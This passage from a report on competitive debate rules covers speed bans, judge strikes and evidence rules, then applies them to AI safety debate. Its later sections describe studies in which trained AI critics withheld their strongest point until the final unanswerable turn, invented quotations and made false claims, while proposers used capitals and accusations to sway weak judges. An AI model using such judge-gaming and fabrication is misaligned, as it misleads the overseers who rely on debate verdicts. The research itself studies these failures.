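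Restricting evidence doesn't remove theory arguments or kritiks, because neither needs a card. The disclosure example in an earlier section took a minute and didn't quote anyone. By about 2001, Debate Central, a University of Vermont website, offered lectures on using "critiques" (another spelling of kritiks) and "counterpositions" in parliamentary debate. The *Proceedings of the Tokyo Conference on Argumentation, Volume 6* (2021) lists some forms of college parliamentary debate among the formats that kritiks had spread to from policy debate.

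Short preparation probably encourages this, for the same reason that short topics encouraged back files. A debater with only 15 minutes to prepare will want arguments that she has already practised and can use on any topic. Vague topics add to the temptation. The topic of the National Parliamentary Debate Association's final in March 2001 was "Despite negative consequences, we should act in accordance with principle". It doesn't specify which principle, who "we" are or what the consequences might be. The side defending it has to define all of these before it can argue anything, and its opponents can then object to the definitions.

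David Africa complained about very fast speech in British, Asian and Australasian parliamentary debate. Those formats differ from the American ones, but they show that debaters can want to talk fast even when they have no evidence cards to read.

The bigger drawback of removing cards is that nobody can check a fact. Suppose one side in a death penalty debate says that an execution costs ten times as much as life imprisonment. The other side can express doubt or offer a different figure from memory, but neither side can show the judge a study. She has to use her own knowledge or decide which speaker sounded more reliable. Inventing a plausible number therefore carries little risk, and debaters get little credit for remembering the right one.

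Coaches complained about unsupported claims long before any format banned quoted evidence. In 1948, three of them listed the worst faults of debaters, and their first choices were poor research, repeated assertions without proof, and sweeping conclusions from too little evidence. Southworth repeats the list in *The 1990s and the Evolution of Debate* and suggests that the three coaches might have thought the remedy, quoted evidence, worse than the faults. A format that bans quoted evidence is therefore likely to bring those faults back.

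Cards give less protection than they appear to if debaters speak too fast for anyone to question the evidence, but they do leave a record. A team that loses to a dubious quotation can look up the source that evening and be ready for it at the next tournament. After a parliamentary round, the losing team has only its memory of what someone said, and the next round is on a different topic.

### Why the restrictions wore off

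CEDA's drift may have happened because the same people ran both kinds of debate. J. A. Johnson of Colorado College co-founded CEDA and the National Parliamentary Debate Association, and directed the National Debate Tournament from 1990 to 1992, according to Young and Cram Helwich. Holt Spicer won the National Debate Tournament as a student in 1951 and 1952, and was coaching at Missouri State when it won CEDA's championship in 1992. Some theorists also borrowed ideas from policy debate. Monroe writes that by 1980 one had proposed judging value topics by policy debate's questions, such as what the problem is and what it would cost to cure it.

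But Howe and his colleagues had also seen policy debate up close, and they left because they disliked what it had become. A coach who has experience with fast debate can teach it, but he still needs a reason to do so in a league founded to avoid it.

Winning is an obvious reason to speak fast. Cheshier describes a former Northwestern coach who had no patience with debaters who complained about fast opponents. She thought the skills weren't hard to learn and those debaters should do the drills. If she was right, a league can't keep speed out by asking for better analysis, because a team with good analysis can also learn to speak fast.

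Programmes that did well under one set of rules also did well under the other. James Roper's Michigan State teams, for example, won CEDA's points championship in 1996, reached the semifinals of the National Debate Tournament in 1998 and made its final in 2000. This is some evidence that both sets of rules rewarded the same skills, at least after they began sharing a topic. But a well-funded programme with talented students might succeed at almost any kind of debate.

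Monroe was describing the drift three years before the merger, so the merger can't have started it, though it may have completed it. By the time of the merger, coaches who wanted slower debate could go to NEDA or parliamentary debate, and those who stayed had less reason to object to sharing a topic with the policy teams.

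## Bans on speed and the choice of judges

A league can also keep policy topics and quoted evidence but tell debaters not to speak fast. The National Forensic Association, an American college league, attempted this in *Lincoln-Douglas Debate* (2013). Its Lincoln-Douglas event is a one-against-one version of policy debate, unlike the high school format of the same name. It is now the only debate event at a national championship where the other 11 events are speeches and dramatic readings. In 2013 the association reminded debaters that some of their judges would not have traditional debate experience.

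The speech times already give debaters less reason to hurry than in two-against-two policy debate. The negative speaks for seven minutes, and the affirmative then has six to reply. If each argument takes 30 seconds and each answer 20, as in the earlier illustrations, the negative makes 14 arguments and the affirmative has time for 18 answers. The affirmative can therefore answer every argument unless the negative speaks more than about 29% faster. But later in the round the negative speaks for six minutes and the affirmative has only three to reply, so speed could still help the negative.

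### What the association changed

In 2013 the association called spreading "antithetical to the purpose and intent of this event". It encouraged judges to warn any debater who spoke too fast, and strongly encouraged them to give her a loss if she ignored the warning, even if she had otherwise won. The national tournament would remove judges who encouraged speed from its judging pool and charge their schools for the rounds they no longer covered. Local tournaments could decide how to respond to such judges.

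The National Forensic Association's *By-Laws* (2023) contain a milder version, dated January of that year.

| | 2013 | 2023 |
|---|---|---|
| Description of spreading | "Antithetical" to the event | None |
| Debaters who speak too rapidly | A warning, then a loss | The same |
| Judges who encourage speed | Removal from the national tournament and a charge to their school | Nothing |
| Amount of evidence | Should not be excessive | Nothing |
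| How to decide the round | Official standard: the stock issues | The stock issues are "recommended", and judges may develop their own standard |

The stock issues are whether the affirmative's plan addresses a real harm, whether something in the present system stands in the way of a solution, whether the plan would work, and whether it falls within the resolution. The negative needs to win only one of them. In 2023 the association still described this as its official standard, but under a heading that labelled it recommended. The association also encouraged judges to develop their own standards and tell debaters about them before the round.

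The association gave no reasons for these changes in the by-laws. This version is probably the current one, since the association put it on its website in February 2026. Some of the cuts may just be editing, because the association shortened its rules on evidence at the same time. But it kept the penalty for fast debaters word for word while dropping the one for judges, which suggests it had at least lost interest in policing judges.

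Nobody seems to have counted how often judges used the penalty. The best evidence is in *Judge Philosophies*, a collection of paradigms mostly from colleges in northern California. In 2018 Ryan Guy of Modesto Junior College, who had coached the event for about a decade, wrote that "almost everyone ignores" the "antithetical" line, and promised never to stop a round because of speed. Jared Anderson of Sacramento State thought the rule made little sense and was hard to interpret. These are the views of a few coaches in one region, but they suggest that the association was struggling to enforce its ban well before it softened the wording.

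### Why the ban is hard to enforce

The association never said how fast "too rapidly" is. It could have set a word limit, because debaters share the text of their evidence and a judge could count the words afterwards. A limit of 1,400 words in a seven-minute speech, for example, would allow an average of 200 a minute. But debaters read their tags more slowly than the quoted passages, so a debater could stay within that limit by spending half the speech on tags and explanations at 120 words a minute and the other half on evidence at 280.

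Without a numerical speed limit, the judge has to decide who should be able to follow the speech. Guy thinks a debater meets the spirit of the rule if a trained debater and judge can understand her. This reading is hard to reconcile with the 2013 rules, where the association wanted speeches to be comprehensible partly because some judges lacked debate experience. The 2023 rules no longer include that explanation, so Guy's reading is now easier to defend.

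The warning also lets a debater benefit from speed before facing any penalty. Suppose the negative speaks at double speed for three minutes, hears a warning, and speaks at normal speed for the other four. He makes 12 arguments before the warning and eight after it. The affirmative still has time for only 18 answers at her normal speed, so she drops two of his 20 arguments even though he slowed down when the judge warned him.

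A debater who ignores warnings takes a bigger risk that may still be worth taking. Suppose speaking fast raises her chance of winning from 50% to 60%. If one judge in six gives her a loss for it, she wins 60% of the remaining five-sixths of her rounds, or 50% overall, and gains nothing. If fewer judges than that enforce the rule, she still gains by talking fast. If judges tell debaters their standards before the round, as the association now encourages, she can slow down for the strict ones and speed up for the rest.

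Some judges expect the debaters to raise the rule themselves. Anderson says he will enforce the event's rules only if a debater argues that her opponent broke them, and a complaint about speed has to be "well developed and explained". The ban therefore becomes another theory argument, and each minute the affirmative spends on it leaves her time for three fewer answers. Anderson also prefers the mildest penalty the rules allow, so she may not win the round even if he agrees with her.

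If both debaters are fast, neither has much reason to complain, because she would be drawing attention to a rule she is breaking too. Even a judge who wants to enforce the ban cannot vote against one fast speaker without rewarding the other. The University of Lynchburg's version of the rule addresses this by letting the judge give both debaters a loss if both ignore her warnings.

Judges may also have taught their own students to speak fast. *A Theory-Centered Model of Debate Assessment* (Corbit, 2017) draws on a 1974 article by J. Robert Cox to describe how college judges first objected to fast, jargon-filled debating in their written decisions, but later accepted it and coached their own students to win with it. Under a ban on speed, a coach who trains his students to speak fast would have to penalize other schools' students for it when he judges, and he might reasonably worry that their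 coaches would do the same to his.

The association's 2013 threat to remove judges could have changed this, but only if someone reported them. A debater who won by speaking fast wouldn't, and the loser might be reluctant to because they could have the same judge again the next month. It was also unclear what counted as encouraging speed. Taure Shimp, another judge in *Judge Philosophies*, says that speed is fine if the debater reads tags slowly and clearly and shares evidence digitally. Anderson says he isn't encouraging anyone to spread, but adds that very few debaters in the event could outpace his note-taking, which a fast debater would probably take as encouragement.

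A milder penalty is easier for judges to apply. Kelsey Paiz of Chabot College says that arguments too fast to follow won't end up on the flow. The fast debater gets no credit for the arguments Paiz missed, and Paiz doesn't have to measure speed, interrupt the round or take a win away from the better debater. This works well with judges who are honest about what they didn't understand, but it won't slow anyone down in front of a judge who can follow 350 words a minute.

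### How two fast teams get a judge who likes speed

A judge who votes against fast speakers can enforce a ban on speed only in the rounds she judges, and many tournaments give teams some control over who judges them. A team can strike a judge, which means the tournament won't assign her to that team's rounds. Under preference ranking, teams also rank the other judges, and the tournament looks for one whom both teams in a round rank highly and about equally. Debaters call this mutual preference, and the National Debate Tournament requires some form of it.

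Paradigms make this possible because teams can learn from them what each judge will do. A judge who applies the stock issues chooses her questions before the round, while a tabula rasa judge may let debaters argue even about whether to enforce a speed rule. Corbit calls standards like the stock issues "external" and those that debaters develop during the round "internal".

Suppose a tournament needs one judge for the next round and five are available. Each team ranks them from 1 to 5 and strikes the judge it ranks last.

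| Judge | How she treats speed | Fast team 1 | Fast team 2 | Slow team |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Enjoys it | 1 | 2 | 5 (strike) |
| B | Accepts it | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| C | Can follow a moderate pace | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| D | Warns fast speakers, then votes against them | 5 (strike) | 4 | 1 |
| E | Has no debate training | 4 | 5 (strike) | 2 |

If the two fast teams meet, their strikes remove D and E. The tournament assigns A or B, and both teams can spread without worrying about a warning. They don't need to coordinate, because each team ranks judges by what suits it, and both prefer the same ones.

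If a fast team meets a slow team, they get judge C, whom they both ranked third. The fast team has to slow down somewhat, and the slow team avoids judge A. Mutual preference therefore protects slow teams too, but how much this matters depends on how many slow teams there are. If eight teams out of ten are fast and the tournament pairs them at random, 62% of rounds are between two fast teams and only 2% are between two slow ones, which are the only rounds where judge D would be an obvious choice.

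A tournament can keep judges like D out of fast rounds only if it has other judges to use. At the National Debate Tournament, a full field of 78 teams debates eight preliminary rounds. With three judges per debate, as Kansas and Binghamton had in 2025, the tournament has to fill 936 judging slots. It requires schools to supply 13 rounds of judging per team, or 1,014 in total, which leaves only about 8% to spare unless it finds extra judges. Most of the unpopular judges will therefore have to work, though the tournament can assign them to the teams that mind them least.

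The National Debate Tournament also limits who can be on the list. Its judges must have heard at least nine rounds on the current topic, which rules out almost everyone who isn't judging regularly that season, so teams that rank these judges are mostly choosing between different kinds of expert.

Teams get more control in the later elimination rounds. They can revise their rankings, and at least the bottom 20 judges on each team's list count as strikes. The tournament then proposes nine judges for each debate. Each team's coach can reject up to two, and the tournament chooses the final panel from the five or more who remain. If a pool contained 20 judges who would vote against fast speakers, a team could use its strikes to avoid all of them.

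Knowing who will judge is valuable enough that the tournament has rules against finding out unfairly. In December 2025 it banned participants from using non-public preference data to predict which judges they would get. It also banned them from building copies of the tournament for this purpose with the companies that provide its tabulation services. Penalties can include exclusion from future tournaments. The organisers evidently thought teams might want to do these things, though the ban isn't evidence that any team had.

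### Whether teams should choose

Preference ranking helps the better case win when it keeps out a judge who would refuse to consider that case. Janene Whitesell, who has taught argumentation for 25 years, says in *Judge Philosophies* that she usually doesn't vote on kritiks and feels much the same about topicality, the argument that the plan falls outside the resolution. A negative team with a very good topicality argument has an honest reason to want a different judge.

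Strikes also help with prejudice that would be hard to prove. The National Debate Tournament requires judges to declare conflicts of interest, such as a family relationship with a debater or a recent coaching job at the debater's school. A judge who dislikes a team's director might not declare it. The team can strike her without accusing her of anything, much as lawyers in some countries can reject a few jurors without giving a reason.

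The main drawback of mutual preference is that it balances the two teams' biases against each other but doesn't correct for biases they share. If one team wants a judge who favours taxes and the other wants one who opposes them, they may have to settle for someone open-minded. But if both want a judge who accepts speed, counts dropped arguments as conceded and knows what "DTD" means, they will get one.

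This also weakens one of the better ways to slow debaters down. Habig observed that debaters slow down for judges who dislike speed, but they don't have to if they can avoid those judges. Judges who want to hear the top teams also have a reason to publish paradigms that those teams like, and a judge who has punished speed may stop doing so to avoid being ranked last.

The objection applies much less to a few strikes than to a full ranking. If 30 judges out of 100 penalise fast speech and each team has three strikes, two fast teams can remove at most six of them. With random assignment, the teams then have about a one in four chance of getting one of the 24 who remain. If both teams rank all 100 judges, the tournament can easily assign them one of the other 70. A league that wanted to protect debaters from hostile judges without letting them avoid strict ones could allow a few strikes and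 assign the remaining judges by lottery.

There is little good data on how much preference ranking changes debates. Corbit examined the final of CEDA's 2014 championship, between Oklahoma and Towson, and found that judges' feedback reinforced speed and jargon. He also notes that most debate associations let only coaches and former debaters judge, which makes judges' paradigms more influential. But we can't separate the effect of ranking from the effect of having nearly all insiders in the pool by looking at one round, because even a judge drawn at random from that pool might like speed.

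The 2025 final between Kansas and Binghamton is slight evidence that ranking doesn't always produce like-minded judges. The five judges disagreed about who had won, although both coaches had presumably approved all of them, since the National Debate Tournament has not revised its procedure for choosing elimination panels since 2021.

An experiment on judge selection would be fairly easy to design. Tournament organizers could assign judges by lottery in half of the preliminary rounds and by mutual preference in the rest, then compare how fast debaters spoke and how often a dropped argument decided the result. They would have to tell teams which method they were using, since teams can only adapt to judges they expect. Researchers can already apply to run studies at the National Debate Tournament, but its committee has to approve them, and teams competing for a national title may not want to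 take part.

### Leagues that kept tighter control

The American Debate Association began in 1985 as a policy debate league with more rules than its rivals. O'Donnell debated in the league as a novice, coached in it and became its president. In *The American Debate Association*, he says its debaters must speak intelligibly and in a way "consistent with the limitations on human speech and listening". This requirement is vague, but it suggests that a speech can be too fast even if a few highly trained judges can follow it.

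The association also had rules on who could compete and put particular effort into its novice and junior varsity divisions. Separating debaters by experience may help more than telling them to slow down, because the gap in speed between opponents is likely to be largest when a student who has never debated meets one with years of practice. Separate divisions reduce that gap without anyone having to measure speaking rates, but they don't stop two equally experienced teams from both speeding up.

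O'Donnell says that many of the rules were controversial both inside and outside the association. He gives no figures on speed, so it is hard to say how well the rules worked. The association now shares a topic with CEDA and the National Debate Tournament, so its debaters can take the same evidence to all three leagues' tournaments, though that doesn't prove that they speak as fast as other debaters.

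Organisers have more control when they run a competition themselves. In the Reagan Foundation's debate series, all judges use an official rubric and decide from the perspective of the average American voter. Judges may give debaters lower scores for excessive jargon. A judge may be more willing to take off a few points than to make a debater lose a round they would otherwise have won, so a small penalty could deter jargon better than a large one that judges don't apply. Judges still have to imagine correctly how the average voter would decide.

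The Christian league NCFCA says very little about speed. Its *Lincoln-Douglas Value Debate Event Rules* (2026) states that delivery "should be civil and comprehensible", but sets no limit in words per minute and states no penalty. The league had shortened its rulebook the year before, removing some rules that gave competitive guidance instead of setting boundaries that officials had to enforce (Gray, 2025, *Rules Published for 2025-2026 Season*). Many of the removed rules concerned online tournaments, so this wasn't a decision to allow faster speech.

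NCFCA probably doesn't need a separate penalty, because it makes debaters responsible for being understood. A judge who couldn't follow a speech can vote against it for that reason alone. This is simpler than the National Forensic Association's procedure, in which the judge first decides that a debater won and then takes the win away. It still depends on judges being willing to count their own confusion against the debater, and McCrady found that some were not.

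The league is much stricter about contact with judges and about what debaters may argue. Debaters can't discuss the substance of the round with a judge outside their speaking time, and spectators can't try to influence the result. No one can advocate a position that conflicts with the league's Foundational Beliefs. This may suit the families who join, but if the better case on a resolution depends on such a position, judges won't hear it, even if the debaters speak slowly.

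## Rules on the order of arguments and on evidence

Bans on speed are hard to enforce partly because judges disagree about how fast is too fast. Rules on the order of arguments and on evidence concern facts that a judge can check. She can look at her notes to see whether a debater made an argument before the rebuttals began, and open a source to see whether it contains the sentence a debater quoted.

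### New arguments in rebuttals

Debaters may introduce new arguments only in the constructive speeches. Otherwise the team that speaks last could save its best objection for the final speech, when the other team can't reply.

The National Forensic Association bans "new lines of argument" in the rebuttals of its Lincoln-Douglas event. It defines these as arguments that are "completely new and unrelated to previous argumentation". Debaters may still clarify their constructive arguments, respond to their opponent's, and read new evidence that extends or clarifies a point already made.

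The event couldn't work without the exception for responses, because the affirmative gives her only constructive before the negative has spoken and has to answer him in rebuttals. But the definition still lets debaters add a lot in rebuttals. Suppose the negative argues in his constructive that national health insurance would raise taxes, then adds in his rebuttal that the taxes would cause a recession and the recession would lead to a war. The affirmative has never heard the part about war, but a judge who applied the definition literally would have to allow it, because it is hardly "unrelated" to what he said before.

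New evidence for an old point can also be unfair if it comes late. Suppose the affirmative says in her constructive that some uninsured people die of treatable illnesses, and in her last speech she reads a study that estimates how many. The negative has had the whole round to dispute the claim, but he can't point out that the study covered only one state. If she had read it in her first rebuttal, he would have had six minutes to respond. A league could fix this by banning new evidence from the final speech, except in reply to evidence that the other side has just read.

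Deliberately holding back an answer is harder to prevent. Suppose the negative says that emergency rooms treat the uninsured, and the affirmative saves her reply about undiagnosed cancer for her last rebuttal instead of giving it in her first. The definition allows this because she is responding to an argument from his constructive. The concession rule gives him some protection, because many judges would count his point as conceded once she had given a speech without answering it.

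She can get around that with a placeholder. In her first rebuttal she says only that "emergency rooms aren't enough", and in her last she presents the argument about cancer as a clarification. The flow shows what she said and when, but the judge still has to decide whether the longer version clarifies the short one or replaces it. A reasonable test is whether the negative could have told from the short version what he needed to answer.

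The flow is also less reliable than it looks, because it contains only what the judge managed to write down. If a debater makes an argument at 350 words a minute and the judge misses it, the argument will seem new to the judge when the debater returns to it in rebuttal.

### Who speaks last

If the two sides in policy debate alternated throughout, the negative would give the last of the eight speeches. Instead, the order switches at the start of the rebuttals, which lets the affirmative speak last but makes its first rebuttal difficult.

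Even without new arguments, the last speaker has an advantage because her opponent can't reply. She can say that he never answered a point when he did, though the judge can check that on the flow, the judge's notes of the debate. She can also compare arguments, for example by saying that the lives saved matter more than the jobs lost. This is allowed, even if she does it in a way he had no reason to expect, because debaters are supposed to compare arguments in rebuttals.

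The last speech is also awkward for a tabula rasa judge. In the earlier rebuttals, she can wait for the other side to object to a new argument. Nobody can object after the final speech, so she must either enforce the ban on new arguments herself or leave it unenforced.

In Public Forum the order never changes, so the team that speaks second also speaks last. Tournaments could estimate how much debaters value the last word by recording how often teams that win the coin toss choose to speak last instead of choosing their side.

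### AI critics that save their best point

Designers of AI debate have run into the same problem. In a common version, one model proposes an answer, a second criticises it, and a judge decides whether the answer is right. Researchers often train a single model to play both parts, which they call self-play. *Suggestions for improving debate protocols in AI safety* describes a 2026 presentation at MATS, a research training programme, on critics trained through self-play. According to the post, the critics learned to withhold their most valuable criticism until the final turn. This account is second-hand, but the result is what one would expect. A criticism made in the final turn gets no reply, so it will tend to win more often than the same criticism made earlier, and training strengthens whatever wins.

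If the critic has only one turn and it comes last, it doesn't even need to hold anything back. Everything it says goes unanswered.

In a comment on the post, Ethan Elasky suggests three remedies. One is to let either debater give up part of its reward for another round. Suppose a win earns one point and an extra round uses up a tenth of a point. The critic, Bob, ends by alleging a mistake, which leaves the proposer, Alice, with a 40% chance of winning. If Bob is bluffing and a reply would raise her chance to 80%, the round adds 0.4 points to her expected reward, so she should request it. If Bob is right and a reply would raise her chance only to 45%, the round adds 0.05 points, so she shouldn't. Bob therefore has less to gain from bluffing at the end. If both debaters want to continue, a random draw decides which of them gives up the points.

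The penalty is hard to set. If it is too low, a debater who is good at confusing the judge can keep accepting it in exchange for more chances to do so. If it is too high, Alice will leave small but real errors uncorrected.

Elasky's second remedy resembles the ban on new arguments in human debate but is stricter. Each side must set out its whole case in its first speech and may then add arguments only in direct response to something new. This rule would stop the affirmative from holding back her point about undiagnosed cancer, because she could have made it one speech earlier. The judge would need instructions or training to enforce the rule. In versions of debate where the two sides work down a tree of increasingly small claims, a debater would have to contest the latest claim and couldn't go back to attack an earlier one.

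The drawback is that some cases are too long to set out in one speech, such as the proof of thousands of pages that Irving and colleagues imagined. Elasky cites Beth Barnes, another debate researcher, as saying that requiring full opening cases limits debate to a class of problems called MA. Roughly, these are problems where one debater can write out a complete proof that the judge can check quickly, with some help from random choices. Debate was meant to handle problems outside this class too.

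The third remedy is to have both debaters speak at the same time, so that neither sees the other's current speech before giving its own. This removes the advantage of having heard more. But each could still save its best arguments for the last pair of speeches, which the other can't answer, so Elasky would combine simultaneous speeches with the rule about responding only to new material.

David Africa is wary of adding roles and rules. Self-play is easiest to analyse when both sides face the same task, and he thinks anything that makes their tasks more different needs a good justification.

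### Whether a rebuttal helps the judge

A simpler response is to let the proposer answer the critic. This gives the last word to the side that made the original claim, as in policy debate. Three research groups tested it in 2026, with different results.

In their experiment on mathematics problems, Kenton and colleagues compared three arrangements. In the first, Alice gave a solution and the judge decided whether her final answer was correct. In the second, Bob criticised the solution before the judge decided. In the third, Alice also replied to Bob's criticism, under a similar word limit. The judge voted eight times on each debate. Alice's reward was the share of votes she won, and Bob's was the remaining share.

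With the normal judge, training with a critic raised Alice's best accuracy from 72.6% to 74.7%. Training her directly on the correct answers gave 77.3%. In preliminary tests, adding a rebuttal gave no further improvement because the judge was already performing well.

The researchers then weakened the judge by turning off its private reasoning and limiting its visible response to fewer than 50 words, so that it could hardly solve the problems itself. This time the rebuttal helped, and the judge's verdicts stayed most accurate with both a critic and a rebuttal, less accurate with only a critic, and least accurate with neither. With the rebuttal, Alice became nearly as accurate under the weakened judge as she had been with only a critic under the normal judge.

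The debates themselves were less encouraging. In front of the weakened judge, Bob routinely invented quotations from Alice's solution or claimed that she had misread the question. When Alice could reply, she used bold type, capital letters and accusations against him. The judge paid more attention to the mathematics in these longer debates, but both debaters had clearly also learned to exploit the judge.

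Arcadia Alignment, a research group, studied 28 programming problems, grid puzzles and formal proofs. For each question the group generated 50 answers, 50 criticisms of each answer and 20 rebuttals to each criticism, at a cost of about $500. It did not train any models, but imitated the effect of training by selecting the versions the judge rated highest. Most of the results come from one debater, Claude Sonnet 4.6, and one judge, a smaller Qwen model that answered only "yes" or "no".

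Adding a critic generally made the selected answers more accurate. Adding a rebuttal improved accuracy further on the programming problems and the puzzles, even compared with giving the proposer extra room to think. On the formal proofs, the rebuttal made the selected answers less accurate and the proposer won more often, which suggests that rebuttals were persuading the judge to accept bad proofs. Selecting the most effective criticisms instead of ordinary ones made no significant difference overall, but there were too few questions to rule out a small effect.

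One of its examples shows how a rebuttal could mislead a judge. A program was meant to calculate how many random steps it takes, on average, to visit every point in a star-shaped network. The critic tested it on a centre with two points attached, and said that the program gave 6 when the right answer was 4. This convinced the judge that the program was almost certainly wrong. It was wrong, but the right answer is 5, because it takes one step to reach the first point and an average of four more to reach the other. If the proposer had had the last word, it could have pointed out the critic's mistake and perhaps won with a program that didn't work.

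Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal (2026) found in *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* that rebuttals made almost no difference. They used 976 programming problems and 120 grid puzzles. A stronger model proposed an answer, and a critic agreed or disagreed with it. Both then gave two rounds of simultaneous speeches before a weaker judge. For comparison, the proposer also argued for its answer without a critic. The researchers scored judges on how well they recognised both right and wrong answers, so a judge couldn't score well by approving every answer.

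| Debater and judge | Task | Gain from debate (points) | Judge checked the answer itself, without critic | Same, with critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.6, Opus 4.5 | Puzzles | 15.7 | 100% | 100% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, Gemini 3 Flash | Puzzles | 14.0 | 88% | 91% |
| Qwen3.5-122B, Qwen3.5-35B | Programming | 14.0 (7.3 with a simpler prompt) | 99% | 98% |
| gpt-oss-120B, gpt-oss-20B | Programming | 1.4 (not significant) | 82% | 31% |
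| Qwen3.5-35B, Qwen3-4B | Programming | −0.2 (not significant) | 67% | 53% |

The last two columns come from a review of cases in which the judge reached the right verdict. In the two pairs where debate didn't help, the critic was no better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones. Once a critic had spoken, these judges also checked less of the work themselves and tended to summarise the critic's opinion instead. *When does debate help a weak judge?* (2026), an update by the same researchers with added mathematics problems, says that debate helps only when the judge is capable enough.

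In the three pairs where debate did help, the critic's first message accounted for the whole gain. When the researchers removed the rebuttals, the judge reached the same verdict in 94% to 99% of cases. If the only goal is to judge a single answer, one criticism may be enough, and it takes less computation than a full debate.

That doesn't contradict the result with the weakened judge. Elasky and colleagues didn't train their critics to win, so the critics couldn't learn to bluff or to save their best point. Bob was trained to win, and his judge could hardly check what he said. A rebuttal probably helps most under those conditions, which are also the ones that worry people about AI debate. But the formal proofs are a warning that a rebuttal can make things worse when the judge can't tell a good reply from a bad one.

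### Quoting, paraphrasing and skipping words

Bob's invented quotations would have broken the rules of both American associations discussed here. The National Forensic Association requires debaters to quote sources directly, accurately and in context. They must make copies of their evidence available to the opponent and judge throughout the round, and the judge may review it afterwards.

The National Speech & Debate Association also lets high school debaters paraphrase, but holds them to the same standard of accuracy as if they had read the full text aloud. Each paraphrase must be of one specific passage, and the debater must have the original with her, with the relevant lines marked. She can summarise a whole book or study only if the information is common knowledge. For example, she could mention social contract theory in general without a source, but would need one for "John Locke's Social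 Contract".

A paraphrase can easily become stronger than the original. If a study found that uninsured people were more likely to die, a debater might report that lack of insurance kills people, even though the study may not have ruled out other explanations, such as poverty. An opponent who can read the marked lines can point that out, while one who hears only the paraphrase has to guess what the study found.

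If an opponent asks for the source of a passage, the debater can show the web page, or the printed page along with the ones before and after it. The neighbouring pages help show whether she has taken the passage out of context. She is responsible for the passage's accuracy even if she got it from a handbook or a summer camp.

The table shows the main violations in the association's 2025–26 manual.

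| Violation | What the debater did | Penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Distortion | Added or deleted words that significantly change the author's conclusion, such as removing "not" | Loss and disqualification from the tournament |
| Non-existent evidence | Couldn't or wouldn't produce the source, or cited one that doesn't contain the evidence | Loss and usually disqualification |
| Clipping | Skipped words while claiming to have read the whole marked passage | Loss |
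| Straw argument | Presented a view that the author described in order to criticise it as the author's own | Loss |
| Ellipsis | Replaced words inside a quotation with dots that aren't in the original | Loss |
| Poor citation or marking | Left out a name or date, or didn't show which words she read | Up to the judge, from nothing to a loss |

Debaters can leave out words when they read a card aloud, as long as the full text stays on the page and they mark which parts they read. Clipping means pretending to have read more of the card than they did. At 350 words a minute, a debater who skips 60 words saves about ten seconds, which is enough for a whole answer in the earlier example of double-speed debate. A judge who reads along may credit the debater with reasoning she never read aloud.

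Clipping is the hardest of these to prove, because the text alone doesn't show what the debater said. Someone has to follow the text word by word as she speaks, or record her. That may be why debaters can appeal a judge's decision on distortion or non-existent evidence but not a decision on clipping.

### Accusing an opponent

In high school debate, a debater can formally accuse an opponent during the round of distorting evidence, using evidence that doesn't exist, or clipping. The judge then stops the round and examines the evidence. The accused debater loses if she finds a violation, and the accuser loses if she doesn't.

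This deters groundless accusations, but less so when the accuser is already losing. A debater who thinks he has an 80% chance of winning if the round continues should accuse his opponent only if he is more than 80% sure that the judge will uphold the charge. If he thinks his chance is only 20%, he gains from any accusation that is more than 20% likely to succeed. The rule therefore discourages debaters who are ahead from reporting violations that probably happened, and gives those who are behind a reason to allege violations that probably didn't.

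A debater can also criticise the evidence without making a formal accusation. The round then continues, and the judge weighs the criticism like any other argument. This is the better choice if the debater thinks a quotation is misleading but can't show that anyone altered it.

After the round, a coach or judge can still allege that a debater distorted evidence or cited evidence that does not exist. They have 20 minutes to tell the officials who run the tournament, and another ten to submit the details in writing. If the officials think the complaint has merit, the accused side gets 20 minutes to respond. If the complaint fails, the accuser loses the round here too.

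If a debater in a National Forensic Association round accuses an opponent of breaking the association's code, the debate stops at once and the judge takes both students to a tournament official. The accuser must then fill out a formal complaint or lose the round.

Without that penalty, a debater could accuse his opponent of making up a quotation, make the judge suspicious, and then decline to pursue the accusation. The opponent would have no way to clear her name, and the suspicion might decide a close round. But the event's rules don make the accuser lose if he files a complaint that turns out to be wrong, so they deter debaters who won't pursue an accusation more than those who make one carelessly.

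Few published accounts describe debaters misusing these procedures. The clearest is the blog post on Ted Turner Debate that complained of "bogus strategic challenges", but it gave no figures. Debate Hotline's theory argument about missing surnames is a milder example. The high school rules leave citation errors to the judge, so a debater can ask her to decide the round on a citation error without risking an automatic loss if she disagrees.

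### Why these rules are easier to enforce

Nobody seems to have counted how often debaters break the rules on evidence, but judges appear to take these rules more seriously than bans on speed. Piotrowski expected nearly all judges to punish debaters who refused to share evidence, whereas Ryan Guy thought almost everyone ignored the line about speed.

Rules against altering evidence are easier to enforce than bans on speed, partly because people can agree on whether a debater broke them. Two judges may disagree about whether a speech was too fast, but they will both see that a debater deleted the word "not" from a quotation. Tournament officials can see it too, so a team can't escape the rule by ranking lenient judges highly, as it can with a ban on speed.

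Opponents also have more reason to report altered quotations than fast speaking. The first debater to prove that the other altered a quotation wins the round, even if both did it, while neither gains by complaining about speed when both speak fast.

The ban on new arguments falls in between. The opponent has a good reason to point out a new argument, at least until the last speech. But the judge often has only her own notes to check it against, and she still has to decide what counts as new.

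The main weakness of the evidence rules is that they do more to keep quotations accurate than to ensure that they support the debater's claims. A debater can put the tag "overburdened courts lead to civil collapse" above an accurate quotation that says only that delays in court reduce public trust. She hasn't changed or omitted any words, so the rule against distortion doesn't apply, and her opponent has to point out that the quotation doesn't support the tag.

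AI debates should be easier to police in one respect, because they produce a complete transcript. A simple program could have compared Bob's quotations with Alice's solution and rejected the ones he made up. Researchers at New York University built a similar check into an experiment with human debaters. But the program wouldn't have caught Bob's false claim that Alice had misread the question, because rejecting it required the judge to read the question and work out what it meant.

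## Whether the human record is a guide for AI debate

Debate leagues have spent decades learning which rules debaters can get around. AI researchers could skip some of that work if the lessons carried over. The argument that they do runs as follows:

1. Human debaters were under strong pressure to win the judge's vote, whether or not they had the better case.
2. Models trained to win debates will be under the same pressure.
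3. The judges in AI debates have much the same weaknesses as the judges in leagues.
4. So rules that worked or failed with human debaters will tend to work or fail with models too.

This report's conclusion about AI debate can be wrong even if its account of human debate is right. For example, bans on fast speaking failed largely because judges wouldn't enforce them, but a program can cut off every AI debater's speech at 150 words.

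### Pressure to win

Students who practise reading evidence backwards clearly want to win, but they usually want other things too, such as a good reputation and a clear conscience. Irving and colleagues allowed for this when they proposed a game in which two people argue over whether a hidden photograph shows a cat or a dog. They suggested assigning the sides at random, because two people free to choose might both prefer to tell the truth.

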